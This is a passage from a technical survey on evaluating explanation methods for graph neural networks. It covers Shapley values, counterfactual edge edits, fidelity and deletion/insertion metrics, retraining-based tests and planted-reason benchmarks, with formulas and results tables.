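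### Removing facts in groups

The most direct solution is to remove facts in sets, but the number of sets grows very quickly. The two-layer network with ten neighbours per node had up to 111 nodes in a receptive field, which leaves 110 candidates. They form 5,995 pairs, 215,820 sets of three, and about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ sets in total. Testing all the pairs is feasible and would detect A and B, but it would miss three facts when any one of them is enough to support the prediction.

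Sometimes the question determines which facts to delete together. For example, an analyst who distrusts one database can delete every fact that came from it and run the model once.

Otherwise, a greedy search is the usual compromise. It removes the fact with the largest effect, measures the remaining facts again on the reduced graph, and repeats. Removing ten of 110 facts this way takes 1,055 passes. In the example, the search removes C first, then A or B at random, and the effect of the other one appears only after that. Putting the facts back one at a time afterward shows that C contributed little to the collapse. As with Kelpie's explanations, an analyst should report the set's size along with its effect.

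A greedy search can also start from an empty graph and add facts. It might add A first, for a gain of 1, then C, for a gain of 0.2, and then B, for a gain of 0. A and B are interchangeable, but the search gives all their credit to whichever it adds first.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence on the order by averaging over all possible orders. In half of them A comes before B and gains 1, and in the other half it gains 0, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B also gets 0.5, and C gets 0.2 because it always adds 0.2. The values add up to the full score of 1.2. As a formula, the value of fact $i$ is

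$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ facts and $\nu(S)$ is the model's output when only the facts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset, which takes $2^n$ runs. For a molecule with 30 atoms, covering every subset of atoms takes more than a billion runs, so most methods sample subsets instead.

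Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole connected subgraphs. It treats a subgraph as a single player and the nodes around it as the other players:

1. Start from the full graph and remove one node at a time, which gives a tree of smaller and smaller connected subgraphs.
2. To score a subgraph, draw 100 random sets of other nodes within reach of the network's layers. For each set, run the model with and without the subgraph, and average the differences.
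3. Explore the branches of the tree that have scored well so far, with some allowance for those the search has rarely visited.
4. Return the subgraph with the highest score among those below a chosen size.

"Without" here means that the nodes' features are set to zero but their edges are kept. If A and B are in the same subgraph, SubgraphX gives them a joint score of 1. But if they are at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected subgraph that includes both must also include a chain of atoms between them, which may make the subgraph exceed the size limit.

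Yuan and colleagues measured the time per explanation on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. The last column gives the drop in the prediction after removing the selected part:

| Method | Time per molecule | Drop in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all combinations of nearby nodes | over 10 hours | – |
| Tree search, 1,000 samples from the whole molecule | 865 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, 100 samples from nearby nodes | 78 s | 0.55 |
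| GNNExplainer | 16 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, plus 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Sampling makes the calculation practical with little apparent loss of quality. Most of the elevenfold gain over the second row probably comes from taking a tenth as many samples, though Yuan and colleagues credit their approximation schemes. With only 100 samples, two facts whose values differ by less than 0.05 could easily be ranked in the wrong order. The gain from adding A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.05.

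GraphSVX, Duval and Malliaros's method, gives separate values to the nodes around a target and to the target's own features. It runs the model on a sample of subsets of these nodes and features, then fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per node or feature. Subsets that contain very few or nearly all of the nodes and features get the most weight in the fit, because individual effects are easiest to separate there. With the right weights, the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

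To save runs, GraphSVX varies the features while all the other nodes are absent, and varies the nodes while all the features are present. With 10 features and 20 nodes, this cuts the number of possible subsets from about a billion to about a million. Duval and Malliaros report that the explanations stay the same. But they could differ if a feature and a neighbour affect the prediction only when both are present. The feature would get no credit because it has no effect in the runs without neighbours, and the neighbour would get full credit instead of half.

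### What a Shapley value leaves open

A Shapley value of 0.5 can describe two opposite situations:

| | Drop without the first fact | Drop without the second | Drop without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough (A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are needed (D, E) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The prediction holds without A but not without D, and their Shapley values don't show this difference. Someone who wants to know whether a prediction would hold without a doubtful fact still has to remove that fact and check.

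This happens because the formula gives every subset size the same total weight. With 110 facts, removing one fact from the full graph gets only 1/110 of the weight in that fact's value. The rest goes to graphs with more facts missing, on average half the facts, and these graphs may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

An interaction score separates the two situations. For a pair of facts $i$ and $j$, it compares their joint contribution with the sum of their separate ones:

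$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \nu(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S \cup \{j\}) + \nu(S)$$

For A and B this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which indicates redundancy. For D and E it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, which indicates that they support the prediction only together. Averaging over the possible sets $S$ gives one score per pair, and the same idea extends to larger groups.

Muschalik and colleagues compute such scores exactly, without sampling, for predictions about whole graphs. Nodes can interact only if they all lie within some node's receptive field, so their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, skips every other group. For a 30-atom molecule, this reduced the number of runs from over a billion to 7,693. The scores showed that the network had classified the molecule as mutagenic mainly because of joint effects within its NO₂ groups, rather than the nitrogen atoms alone.

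The shortcut requires the network's final step to combine the node vectors linearly. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced that step with a nonlinear one, interactions appeared between atoms that shared no receptive field. The shortcut also doesn't help with a prediction about a single node, because all the candidates are in one receptive field and can interact.

Shapley values can recreate the original ranking problem. If any one of six facts is enough to produce the score of 1, each gets 1/6, or about 0.17, and C ranks first again with 0.2. Treating the six as one player gives them their joint value of 1, but the analyst first has to know that they are duplicates.

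### The smallest set of deletions that changes the answer

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of facts whose removal changes the predicted class. Researchers call this set a counterfactual explanation. In the three-fact example, if the class changes when the score falls below 0.5, this set is A and B.

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for such a set of edges for a single node. Each edge in the node's receptive field has an adjustable number. If the logistic function maps that number to less than 0.5, the edge is deleted and the program recomputes the degrees, so this is structural deletion. Gradient descent then lowers the loss

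$$\mathbf{1}[\text{class unchanged}]\,\log p + \beta \cdot (\text{number of deleted edges})$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original class. The first term pushes that probability down until the class changes, and the second keeps the set small. The program repeats this up to 500 times and keeps the smallest set that changed the class.

They tested the method on three artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as cycles and grids, where a network predicts whether a node belongs to a pattern. They compared it with random deletions, keeping the smallest successful set in each case:

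| Graph | Edges in the receptive field | No set found | Edges deleted | Edges deleted by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 19 | 21% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Tree-Grid | 34 | 7% | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| BA-Shapes | 1,106 | 39% | 2.4 | 503 |

For nodes in a pattern, 94% to 96% of the sets contained only edges from that pattern. Random search found a set for every node, although often a very large one. So when CF-GNNExplainer found nothing, its search had missed a set of deletions that would have changed the prediction. Because the search can miss sets, the smallest one it finds may not be the smallest that exists.

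Lucic and colleagues also deleted the top edges chosen by GNNExplainer. On BA-Shapes, deleting the top five left the predicted class unchanged for 81% of nodes. GNNExplainer wasn't designed for this, but the result shows that deleting the top-ranked edges doesn't always change a prediction.

A smallest set doesn't rank its members, and when a prediction needs several facts together, the set includes only some of them. In the earlier example, deleting D alone changes the answer, so a smallest set that contains D leaves out E.

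If the output is a number, there is no class to change, so the analyst has to choose a target. Rizki, Lekbour and Renton (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, adapted CF-GNNExplainer to predicted properties of molecules by suppressing messages until the prediction changed by a chosen percentage. For polarizability, they succeeded for 98.9% of 1,000 molecules when the target was −25%, but for only 70.7% when it was +50%. Their definition of success was loose, with a mean relative error of 18% for the first target and 14% for the second. They conclude that the method must also be able to insert edges.

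### Adding edges as well

Some predictions depend on facts missing from the graph. In an example from Villia's *A framework for Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a model might predict a higher risk for a patient if two drugs interacted. If the graph does not contain that interaction, no deletion can reveal its effect.

The earliest counterfactual methods only deleted edges, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026). Several recent methods also add edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) adapts its way of adding edges from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a model. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) uses the model's gradients to choose which edges to add or delete and which features to change.

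Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) present a method called DR-CFGNN in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. It first runs SubgraphX to find the part of the graph that supports the current class, and deletes a few edges from it. A link predictor trained on graphs of all classes then proposes missing edges to add that are typical of a different class. The method tries random combinations of these edits, keeps those that change the class, and gives priority to small sets that lower the original class's probability the most.

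They compared it with other methods on molecules that may or may not cross the blood-brain barrier, and on tweets, which they represent as graphs of words labelled by sentiment. "Changed" is the share of graphs for which a method found a set of edits that changed the class:

| Method | Molecules: changed | Molecules: edits | Tweets: changed | Tweets: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² (deletions only) | 22% | 2.05 | 1% | 1.60 |
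| Random search | 65% | 1.57 | 44% | 1.42 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.49 | 82% | 8.15 |
| DR-CFGNN | 81% | 3.00 | 42% | 4.47 |

The three methods that can add edges change far more predictions than CF² does. But CF² also differs from them in other ways, so a fair test would run the same method with and without edge additions.

Random search is the most informative comparison. It tries small sets first and stops at a time limit. On the molecules, DR-CFGNN clearly changed more predictions. On the tweets, random search did slightly better with a third as many edits, and it was faster too, at 59 seconds per graph compared with 88 for DR-CFGNN including SubgraphX. (The average numbers of edits cover only the graphs where each method succeeded, so they flatter methods that solve only the easy cases.)

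Villia and colleagues also tested whether smaller subsets of the edits would have changed the class. For DR-CFGNN, almost none did. For CF² and D4Explainer, about 60% of the subsets did on an artificial dataset called BA-2Motifs, so many of their edits were unnecessary.

The edits can also be unstable. Many different sets of edits can change the same prediction, and a method may report a different one each time. After a small change to a molecule's graph, usually a single edge, the overlap between a method's old and new edits, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for DR-CFGNN, 0.34 for CF², and 0.04 for RSGG-CE, another method that adds edges.

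In BA-2Motifs, every graph contains either a five-node cycle or a "house", which is the same cycle with one extra edge. A single edit can therefore turn one pattern into the other, and for every graph, random search found a single edit that changed the predicted class. But about 40% of those edits touched no node of the pattern. They are still valid counterfactuals because they change the classifier's prediction, even though the edited edges have nothing to do with the correct label.

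## How is a ranking tested when the right answer is unknown?

For most predictions, nobody knows which facts the model relied on, so a ranking can't be compared with a correct one. Researchers instead remove the top-ranked facts, or keep only those, and check whether the model's output changes as it should.

### Fidelity

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the standard definitions. Write $f(G)$ for the model's output for its original prediction on graph $G$, and $R$ for the set of top-ranked facts. The two kinds of fidelity are

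$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(R)$$

averaged over many predictions. Fidelity+ is the drop in output when the top facts are missing, so a high value is good. Fidelity− is the drop when the model has only the top facts, so a low value is good. The output is usually a probability, and another version of both scores uses accuracy instead.

The two can give different results for the same fact. In the earlier example, A or B alone adds 1 to the score, having both adds nothing more, and C adds 0.2. In the other example, the score is 1 only if D and E are both present.

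| Facts selected | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

A is nearly enough for the prediction on its own but isn't necessary, while D is necessary but isn't enough on its own. An analyst who reports only one of the two scores would miss this difference.

The number of selected facts also matters. Selecting everything in the receptive field gives a perfect fidelity− of 0 but explains nothing. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network gives different outputs for different neighbourhoods, the whole receptive field is the only set where every fact matters and no change outside the set does. This holds whatever the network has learned. Any smaller explanation is therefore imperfect, and its score is meaningful only when compared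 with the score of another set of the same size.

The simplest comparison is with a random set. Removing any ten edges may change a model's output, so if the ranking is good, removing the ten top-ranked edges should change it more than removing ten random ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) applied this check to models that select their own evidence. Azzolin and colleagues reported that the models seemed to depend more on random subgraphs than on the subgraphs they gave as explanations.

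### Deletion and insertion curves

Fidelity does not depend on the order of the facts within the selected set. One test of the order is to remove the facts one at a time from the top of the ranking and plot the output against the share removed. With a good ranking, this deletion curve falls early. An insertion curve starts with no facts and adds them in the same order, so with a good ranking it should rise early. The area under each curve summarizes it in one number, and the average area over many random orders is the baseline.

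These are the areas for A, B and C:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| A, C, B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Average of all orders | 0.82 | 0.82 |

No single order is best for both tests. The best order for deletion is A, B, C, because it removes the interchangeable facts, A and B, first. The best order for insertion is A, C, B, because B adds nothing once A is present.

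This test is partly circular for a ranking based on removal. The ranking puts first the fact whose removal changes the output most, so no other method can do better at the first step. Only the later steps, where several facts are missing at once, test it independently. In this example, the removal-based ranking puts C first, which gives the steepest first step, but it does worse than a random order over the whole curve.

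Other methods have similar advantages. GNNExplainer minimizes a loss that is close to what fidelity− measures. As described earlier, a ranking also tends to do better when the test removes edges the same way as the method that built it.

### A test for predicted links

Borile and colleagues seem to have run the first systematic test of such rankings for link prediction. They compared GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients with deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which both work backwards from the output. Deconvolution passes a signal back through the network to find the inputs that activate it, and LRP divides the output among the inputs, one layer at a time, by fixed rules.

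Borile and colleagues began with two kinds of artificial networks in which the reason for a link is known. In a stochastic block model, nodes belong to groups and mostly link within their group, so the edges inside the group are the reason for a link. In a Watts–Strogatz graph, a link should exist if it completes a triangle, so the reason is the triangle's other two sides. Each node's only feature was an identity number. The researchers trained a GIN on part of each graph and explained the held-out links, except the few that the generator had placed at random.

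Sensitivity is the share of relevant edges that a method marked as important, and specificity is the share of irrelevant edges that it marked as unimportant. In the block model, GNNExplainer had the best specificity but poor sensitivity, because its small masks can't cover a whole group, where many edges are relevant. On the Watts–Strogatz graphs, where only a few edges are relevant, GNNExplainer did about as well as the other methods. These results rest on the assumption that the trained model had learned the rule that generated the graph.

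Real networks have no such rule, so for them Borile and colleagues used the two curves and defined an area score relative to random order. $A_+$ is the area between the two curves where the ranking's curve lies above the random one, and $A_-$ is the area where it lies below. $U$ is the entire area above the random curve and $L$ the entire area below it. The scores are

$$s_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{A_+}{U} - \frac{A_-}{L}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{del}} = \frac{A_-}{L} - \frac{A_+}{U}$$

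If the area above a random insertion curve is 0.4, and the area between that curve and a ranking's curve is 0.3, the ranking scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse. Insertion scores can't be compared with deletion scores because their formulas divide by different areas.

The tests covered the citation networks Cora and PubMed and a network of interactions between 1,514 approved drugs. These are the median insertion scores for a GIN encoder with an inner-product decoder:

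| Method | Cora edges | Cora features | PubMed edges | PubMed features | Drug edges | Drug features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

And these are the deletion scores:

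| Method | Cora edges | Cora features | PubMed edges | PubMed features | Drug edges | Drug features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Deconvolution | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| LRP | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.36 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Integrated Gradients is best or tied for best in every column, and LRP is mostly no better than random. Scores vary a lot from link to link, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 for most insertion scores.

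Integrated Gradients may lead partly because its scores are signed. It puts facts that count against a link at the bottom of the ranking, so they enter an insertion curve last, while GNNExplainer can't separate them from irrelevant ones. Integrated Gradients also starts from an empty baseline and works up to the full input, much as the insertion test does.

### When the decoder or the encoder changes the result

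All the scores in the two tables are for an inner-product decoder. On the artificial graphs, Borile and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the decoder, and the explanations were drastically worse for the one that used cosine similarity. They report this in detail for Integrated Gradients and say the other methods gave similar results.

Hiding information can make two nodes look more alike. For example, the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ have an inner product of 6 and a cosine of 0.6. If a mask hides the second entry of both, the inner product falls to 3, but the cosine rises to 1. A method that searches for the mask with the highest output will therefore hide as much as it can, and GNNExplainer marked no edges or features as important. Gradient methods fail in another way, because dividing by the vectors' lengths pushes the methods' scores towards zero.

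The results also depend on the encoder. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE) reached an AUC of 0.952, and the GIN reached 0.904. But every method's edge rankings were hardly better than random with the VGAE and clearly better than random with the GIN. Borile and colleagues conclude that the VGAE takes most of its information from the papers' features, and that the GIN also uses the citations.

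An area score near 0 may mean that the ranking is bad, or that the edges affect the model's output so little that no ranking of them could score well. Deleting all the edges at once would help to tell these apart. If the output hardly changes, there is probably little effect to rank.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Halfway along a deletion curve, the model's input is a graph with half its edges missing. The model may never have trained on such a graph, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing edges mattered. Fidelity− has the same problem, often more severely, because it keeps only a fragment of the graph.

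Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, show this with molecules. They took toxic molecules and kept only the fragments that explain the toxicity. A trained network computed vectors for these fragments that lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. A correct explanation would therefore score badly on Fidelity−.

Another test used the worst possible ranking. In one artificial dataset, every graph contains either a house-shaped or a grid-shaped subgraph attached to a random network, and the class depends only on which shape is present. The worst ranking puts the edges of the random network first, so removing edges in that order should leave the accuracy unchanged for a long time. The accuracy fell instead, so at least part of the fall in an ordinary deletion test comes from the damage to the graph.

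### Repair by retraining

GInX-Eval deals with this by letting the model get used to the reduced graphs:

1. Rank the edges of every training and test graph with the method under test.
2. Remove the top 10% from all of them.
3. Fine-tune the trained model on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.

The score after removing a share $t$ of the edges is

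$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t)$$

A high score means the model could not recover without those edges. With fine-tuning, the worst possible ranking no longer lowered the accuracy, which is what should happen.

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards rankings that put the most informative edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

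EdgeRank is 0.4 if removing the first tenth of the edges lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5, but 0.08 if the same drop comes only in the last step.

A fidelity score tests the model as it is, whereas GInX-Eval fine-tunes the model to test whether the remaining edges hold enough information to learn the task again. Tests on knowledge graphs that delete an explanation and retrain the model also test this. In both kinds of test, a fact that the original model relies on can seem unimportant if another fact can replace it.

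This may explain why the results of Amara and colleagues differ so much from those for links. They tested a dozen methods on six datasets of whole graphs. Removing edges at random did more harm than removing those chosen by Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM (another gradient method), PGExplainer, RCExplainer, or one-by-one removal. GNNExplainer was among the better methods. In the study of links by Borile and colleagues, Integrated Gradients came first and GNNExplainer was well behind. Because the two studies also used different tasks, we can't tell from them how much of the reversal is due to fine-tuning.

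The random baseline in GInX-Eval is somewhat suspect, though. On every dataset where the correct edges are known, except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much harm as removing the correct ones. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few of them at random is enough to cause the harm. But if the correct edges score no better than random ones, the test has little power to recognize a good ranking, although it can still expose a poor one.

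The models were also hard to disturb. On the four datasets that weren't artificial, the score rose by at most 30%, and on one of handwritten digits by only about a hundredth. The test also takes a lot of computation because every method needs nine rounds of fine-tuning, so Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other tests rather than for routine use.

### Repair by removing less

Robust Fidelity, which Zheng and others proposed in 2023, deletes fewer edges at a time and leaves the model unchanged. As Azzolin and colleagues describe it, robust fidelity+ repeatedly deletes a random part of the selected edges and averages the change in output. Robust fidelity− does the same with the unselected edges. The graphs stay closer to the original, so unfamiliar input is less likely to distort the model's output.

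This test measures how much the output changes on average when some of the top facts are randomly deleted, which puts redundant facts at a disadvantage. Suppose each selected fact is deleted with a probability of 0.3. The output drops by 1 if A and B are both missing, which happens in 9% of trials, so that pair scores 0.09. For D and E, losing either fact causes the same drop, which happens in 51% of trials, so that pair scores 0.51. Ordinary fidelity+ gives both pairs a score of 1.

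*F-Fidelity* (2024) combines random deletion with fine-tuning to address a weakness in retraining tests. An explainer picks different edges for different classes, so the pattern of missing edges can reveal the class. If it always removed ring bonds from toxic molecules and chain bonds from the others, a fine-tuned model could learn to classify molecules by which bonds are missing. The accuracy would stay high, and the removed edges would seem unimportant. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts removed, without using any explainer, and then uses that model to test all of them. The results describe the fine-tuned model, which has learned to handle incomplete inputs. Applying them to the original model requires assuming that both models rely on the same information.

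Another option is to build a model that can be explained without removing nodes. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) restricts the operations in a network so that each output is exactly a sum of contributions from the nodes' features. One forward and one backward pass compute all the contributions, but the restricted network is slightly less accurate. The factors that multiply the features depend on the whole input, so deleting a node can change the contributions of the others. As in the four-node example, contributions that sum exactly to the output don't have to equal the effects of removal.

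### Scores that can't be exchanged

Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that most of these scores fit one template. Each is computed by changing the graph in some permitted way and measuring how much the output shifts. The scores differ in which changes are permitted and how the shift is measured. The paper proves that, for some models and graphs, the same explanation gets the best possible score under one set of permitted changes and the worst under another.

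To see whether this happens in practice, they tested three models that select their own evidence on artificial graphs with planted patterns. One test either deleted random edges outside the explanation or replaced everything outside it with parts of another graph. The other test only deleted edges. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Model | Familiar graphs: replace or delete | Familiar graphs: delete only | Shifted graphs: replace or delete | Shifted graphs: delete only |
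|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

The best model changes with the test in both halves of the table. Most gaps between the top models are no bigger than the variation between training runs, so these reversals are weak evidence on their own. The proof is a better reason to distrust a fidelity score reported without a description of the test.

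A second result is that fidelity+ can fail to penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. In a one-layer network applied to a chain of nodes, where each node sends messages to the next, only the last edge can affect the final node. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same fidelity+ as one containing the entire chain, because removing either stops all messages to the final node. Robust Fidelity doesn't penalize the extra edges either, since the chance of deleting the one relevant edge doesn't depend on how many others are selected.

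Azzolin and colleagues fix this by deleting a set number of edges from the explanation. If only one edge is relevant, deleting one edge at random removes it half of the time when the explanation has two edges, and a tenth of the time when it has ten. For GSAT, extending the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the robust version of fidelity+ from 18 to 21, which makes the longer explanations look slightly better, but lowered the new score from 54 to 34.

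### Explanations that pass without explaining

An explanation can also pass these tests while leaving out everything the model used. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Each graph's class depends on whether it has more red or blue nodes. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have nothing to do with the class.

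The first part of the model takes the whole graph and selects a small piece of it, and the second part predicts the class from that piece alone. Suppose the first part selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise. The second part then only has to map green to one class and violet to the other. Every prediction is correct, but the explanation is always a node that carries no information about the class. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way.

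Fidelity− can miss this. If only the green node is left, the first part counts no red or blue nodes, which is a tie, so it selects green again and the prediction stays the same. Robust Fidelity misses it because it deletes edges, and the model only counts nodes. Fidelity+ doesn't detect it either, because removing the green node can change the output, since the second part reads the answer from it. The green node is an influencer by the definition used here, but a ranking that included only that node would leave out the red and blue nodes that decided the outcome.

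Their remedy, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), tries many graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. If $G'$ contains the green node and a few blue nodes but no red ones, the prediction flips, and the test rejects the explanation. In practice, the program samples a limited number of graphs because there are too many to try.

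To compare the tests, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give irrelevant explanations on purpose, such as punctuation marks for the sentiment of a sentence or background pixels for a handwritten digit. Accuracy was at most two points lower than with ordinary training. They then counted how many of these explanations each test rejected, with up to 50 changed graphs per explanation. These are the percentages for GSAT:

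| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

EST is the most reliable of the four, but it rejects only about half of the useless explanations for the coloured nodes. Trying more graphs raises this to about 65%.

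A test that rejected everything would also do well in this table, so EST must also be checked on good explanations. When GSAT was trained normally on the digits, it mostly selected the digit itself, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. EST can still reject a good explanation if one of the graphs it tries is too strange for the model. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider approving a misleading explanation worse.

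Useless explanations also appeared without any manipulation, when training pushed the models towards small explanations. A model called SMGNN classified 87% of the digits correctly while selecting background pixels. EST rejected nearly all of its explanations and fidelity− rejected 69%. However, none of the tests rejected any of GSAT's explanations for the sentences, even though each was padded to include the whole graph.

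### Testing explanations on new kinds of data

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, February 2026) proposes a different kind of test. If an explanation identifies the real cause of an outcome, a model that concentrates on that cause should keep working when other things change.

They divide a dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, and train a model on one part. An explainer marks the nodes it considers important. They then train a second model with a penalty on the gradients of all the other nodes, which discourages the model from using them, and test both models on the remaining parts. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative gain:

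$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{guided}} - P_{\mathrm{base}}}{P_{\mathrm{base}}} \times 100\%$$

where $P$ is the balanced accuracy on the new data. If the ordinary model reaches 60% and the guided one 66%, the score is 10%. The experiments cover 11,200 models, with eight explainers, four architectures, two artificial datasets and two of molecules. Random explanations are a useful control here too, because a penalty on gradients might help a model generalize whichever nodes it applies to.

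The score avoids damaged graphs, since the second model trains and runs on complete ones. But it measures whether a ranking reflects patterns in the data rather than what the model relies on. Suppose a model recognizes toxic molecules by a fragment that happens to be common among the toxic ones in its training data. An explainer that correctly reports this fragment would get a low score, because the fragment doesn't help identify toxicity in other molecules.

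## Do rankings recover known reasons, and do they help people?

Several of the tests described earlier used planted reasons. Researchers decide which nodes or edges determine each label or link, train a model on the graphs, and check whether a ranking puts those nodes or edges first. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, used graph tasks of this kind because a program can compute the right answer, which is expensive to collect for images and text.

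One common score is the AUC, here the chance that a planted node ranks above another node of the same graph. Another is the share of the total score that falls on the planted nodes,

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in T} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of node $i$ and $T$ is the planted set. The AUC of a random ranking is 0.5, but the baseline for the share depends on the graph. If five of 12 nodes are planted, giving every node the same score already yields a share of 0.42.

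### The model may have a different reason

A planted reason determines the labels, but the trained model may arrive at them another way. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to asking the model what it was thinking. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object for this reason to testing explanations against planted reasons, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes three of the test's pitfalls.

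One problem is redundancy, where more than one feature predicts the label. Suppose every toxic molecule in an artificial dataset contains a planted ring, and the generator also happens to give each of them an extra chlorine atom. A model can classify perfectly from the chlorine alone. If it does, a test that scores explainers against the planted ring gives zero to an explainer that correctly reports the chlorine and full marks to one that wrongly reports the ring.

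Weak models cause a similar problem. A model that is right 60% of the time on a two-class task has learned little about the planted reason, so an accurate explanation of its predictions may not match that reason.

The last pitfall is a planted reason that is too easy to find. On some benchmarks, picking a random node or edge is enough to find it. *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that personalized PageRank did best on the common artificial benchmarks. Personalized PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk from the target visits them, without running the model, so a high score on those benchmarks is poor evidence that a method can explain a model.

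A prediction may also have no particular node or edge as its reason. For example, if one class consists of graphs with a planted grid and the other of graphs without one, a model can detect the grid and assign every graph that lacks it to the second class by default.

### Two rules for the same labels

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a redundant reason in benchmarks that many papers use. They used four artificial datasets to train a GIN, another message-passing network called GC, and a graph echo state network (GESN), whose internal weights stay at their initial values. The best version of each network classified every graph correctly.

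The BA2Motif dataset has the cycles and "houses" described earlier. The extra edge in a house raises the average degree of a 25-node graph from 2 to 2.08. A model can therefore separate the classes perfectly by counting edges, without recognizing either shape. The average degree also separates the classes in two of the other three datasets, but not in the fourth, where the colour of a house determines the class.

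Fontanesi and colleagues scored the same explanations against both rules. For the rule based on degree, they counted nodes with more than three edges as the right answer, because those nodes raise the average. These are the AUCs on BA2Motif for Integrated Gradients and for CAM, a method that splits the network's raw score into one contribution per node:

| Network | Explainer | Planted shape | High-degree nodes |
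|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GC | CAM | 0.84 | 0.97 |

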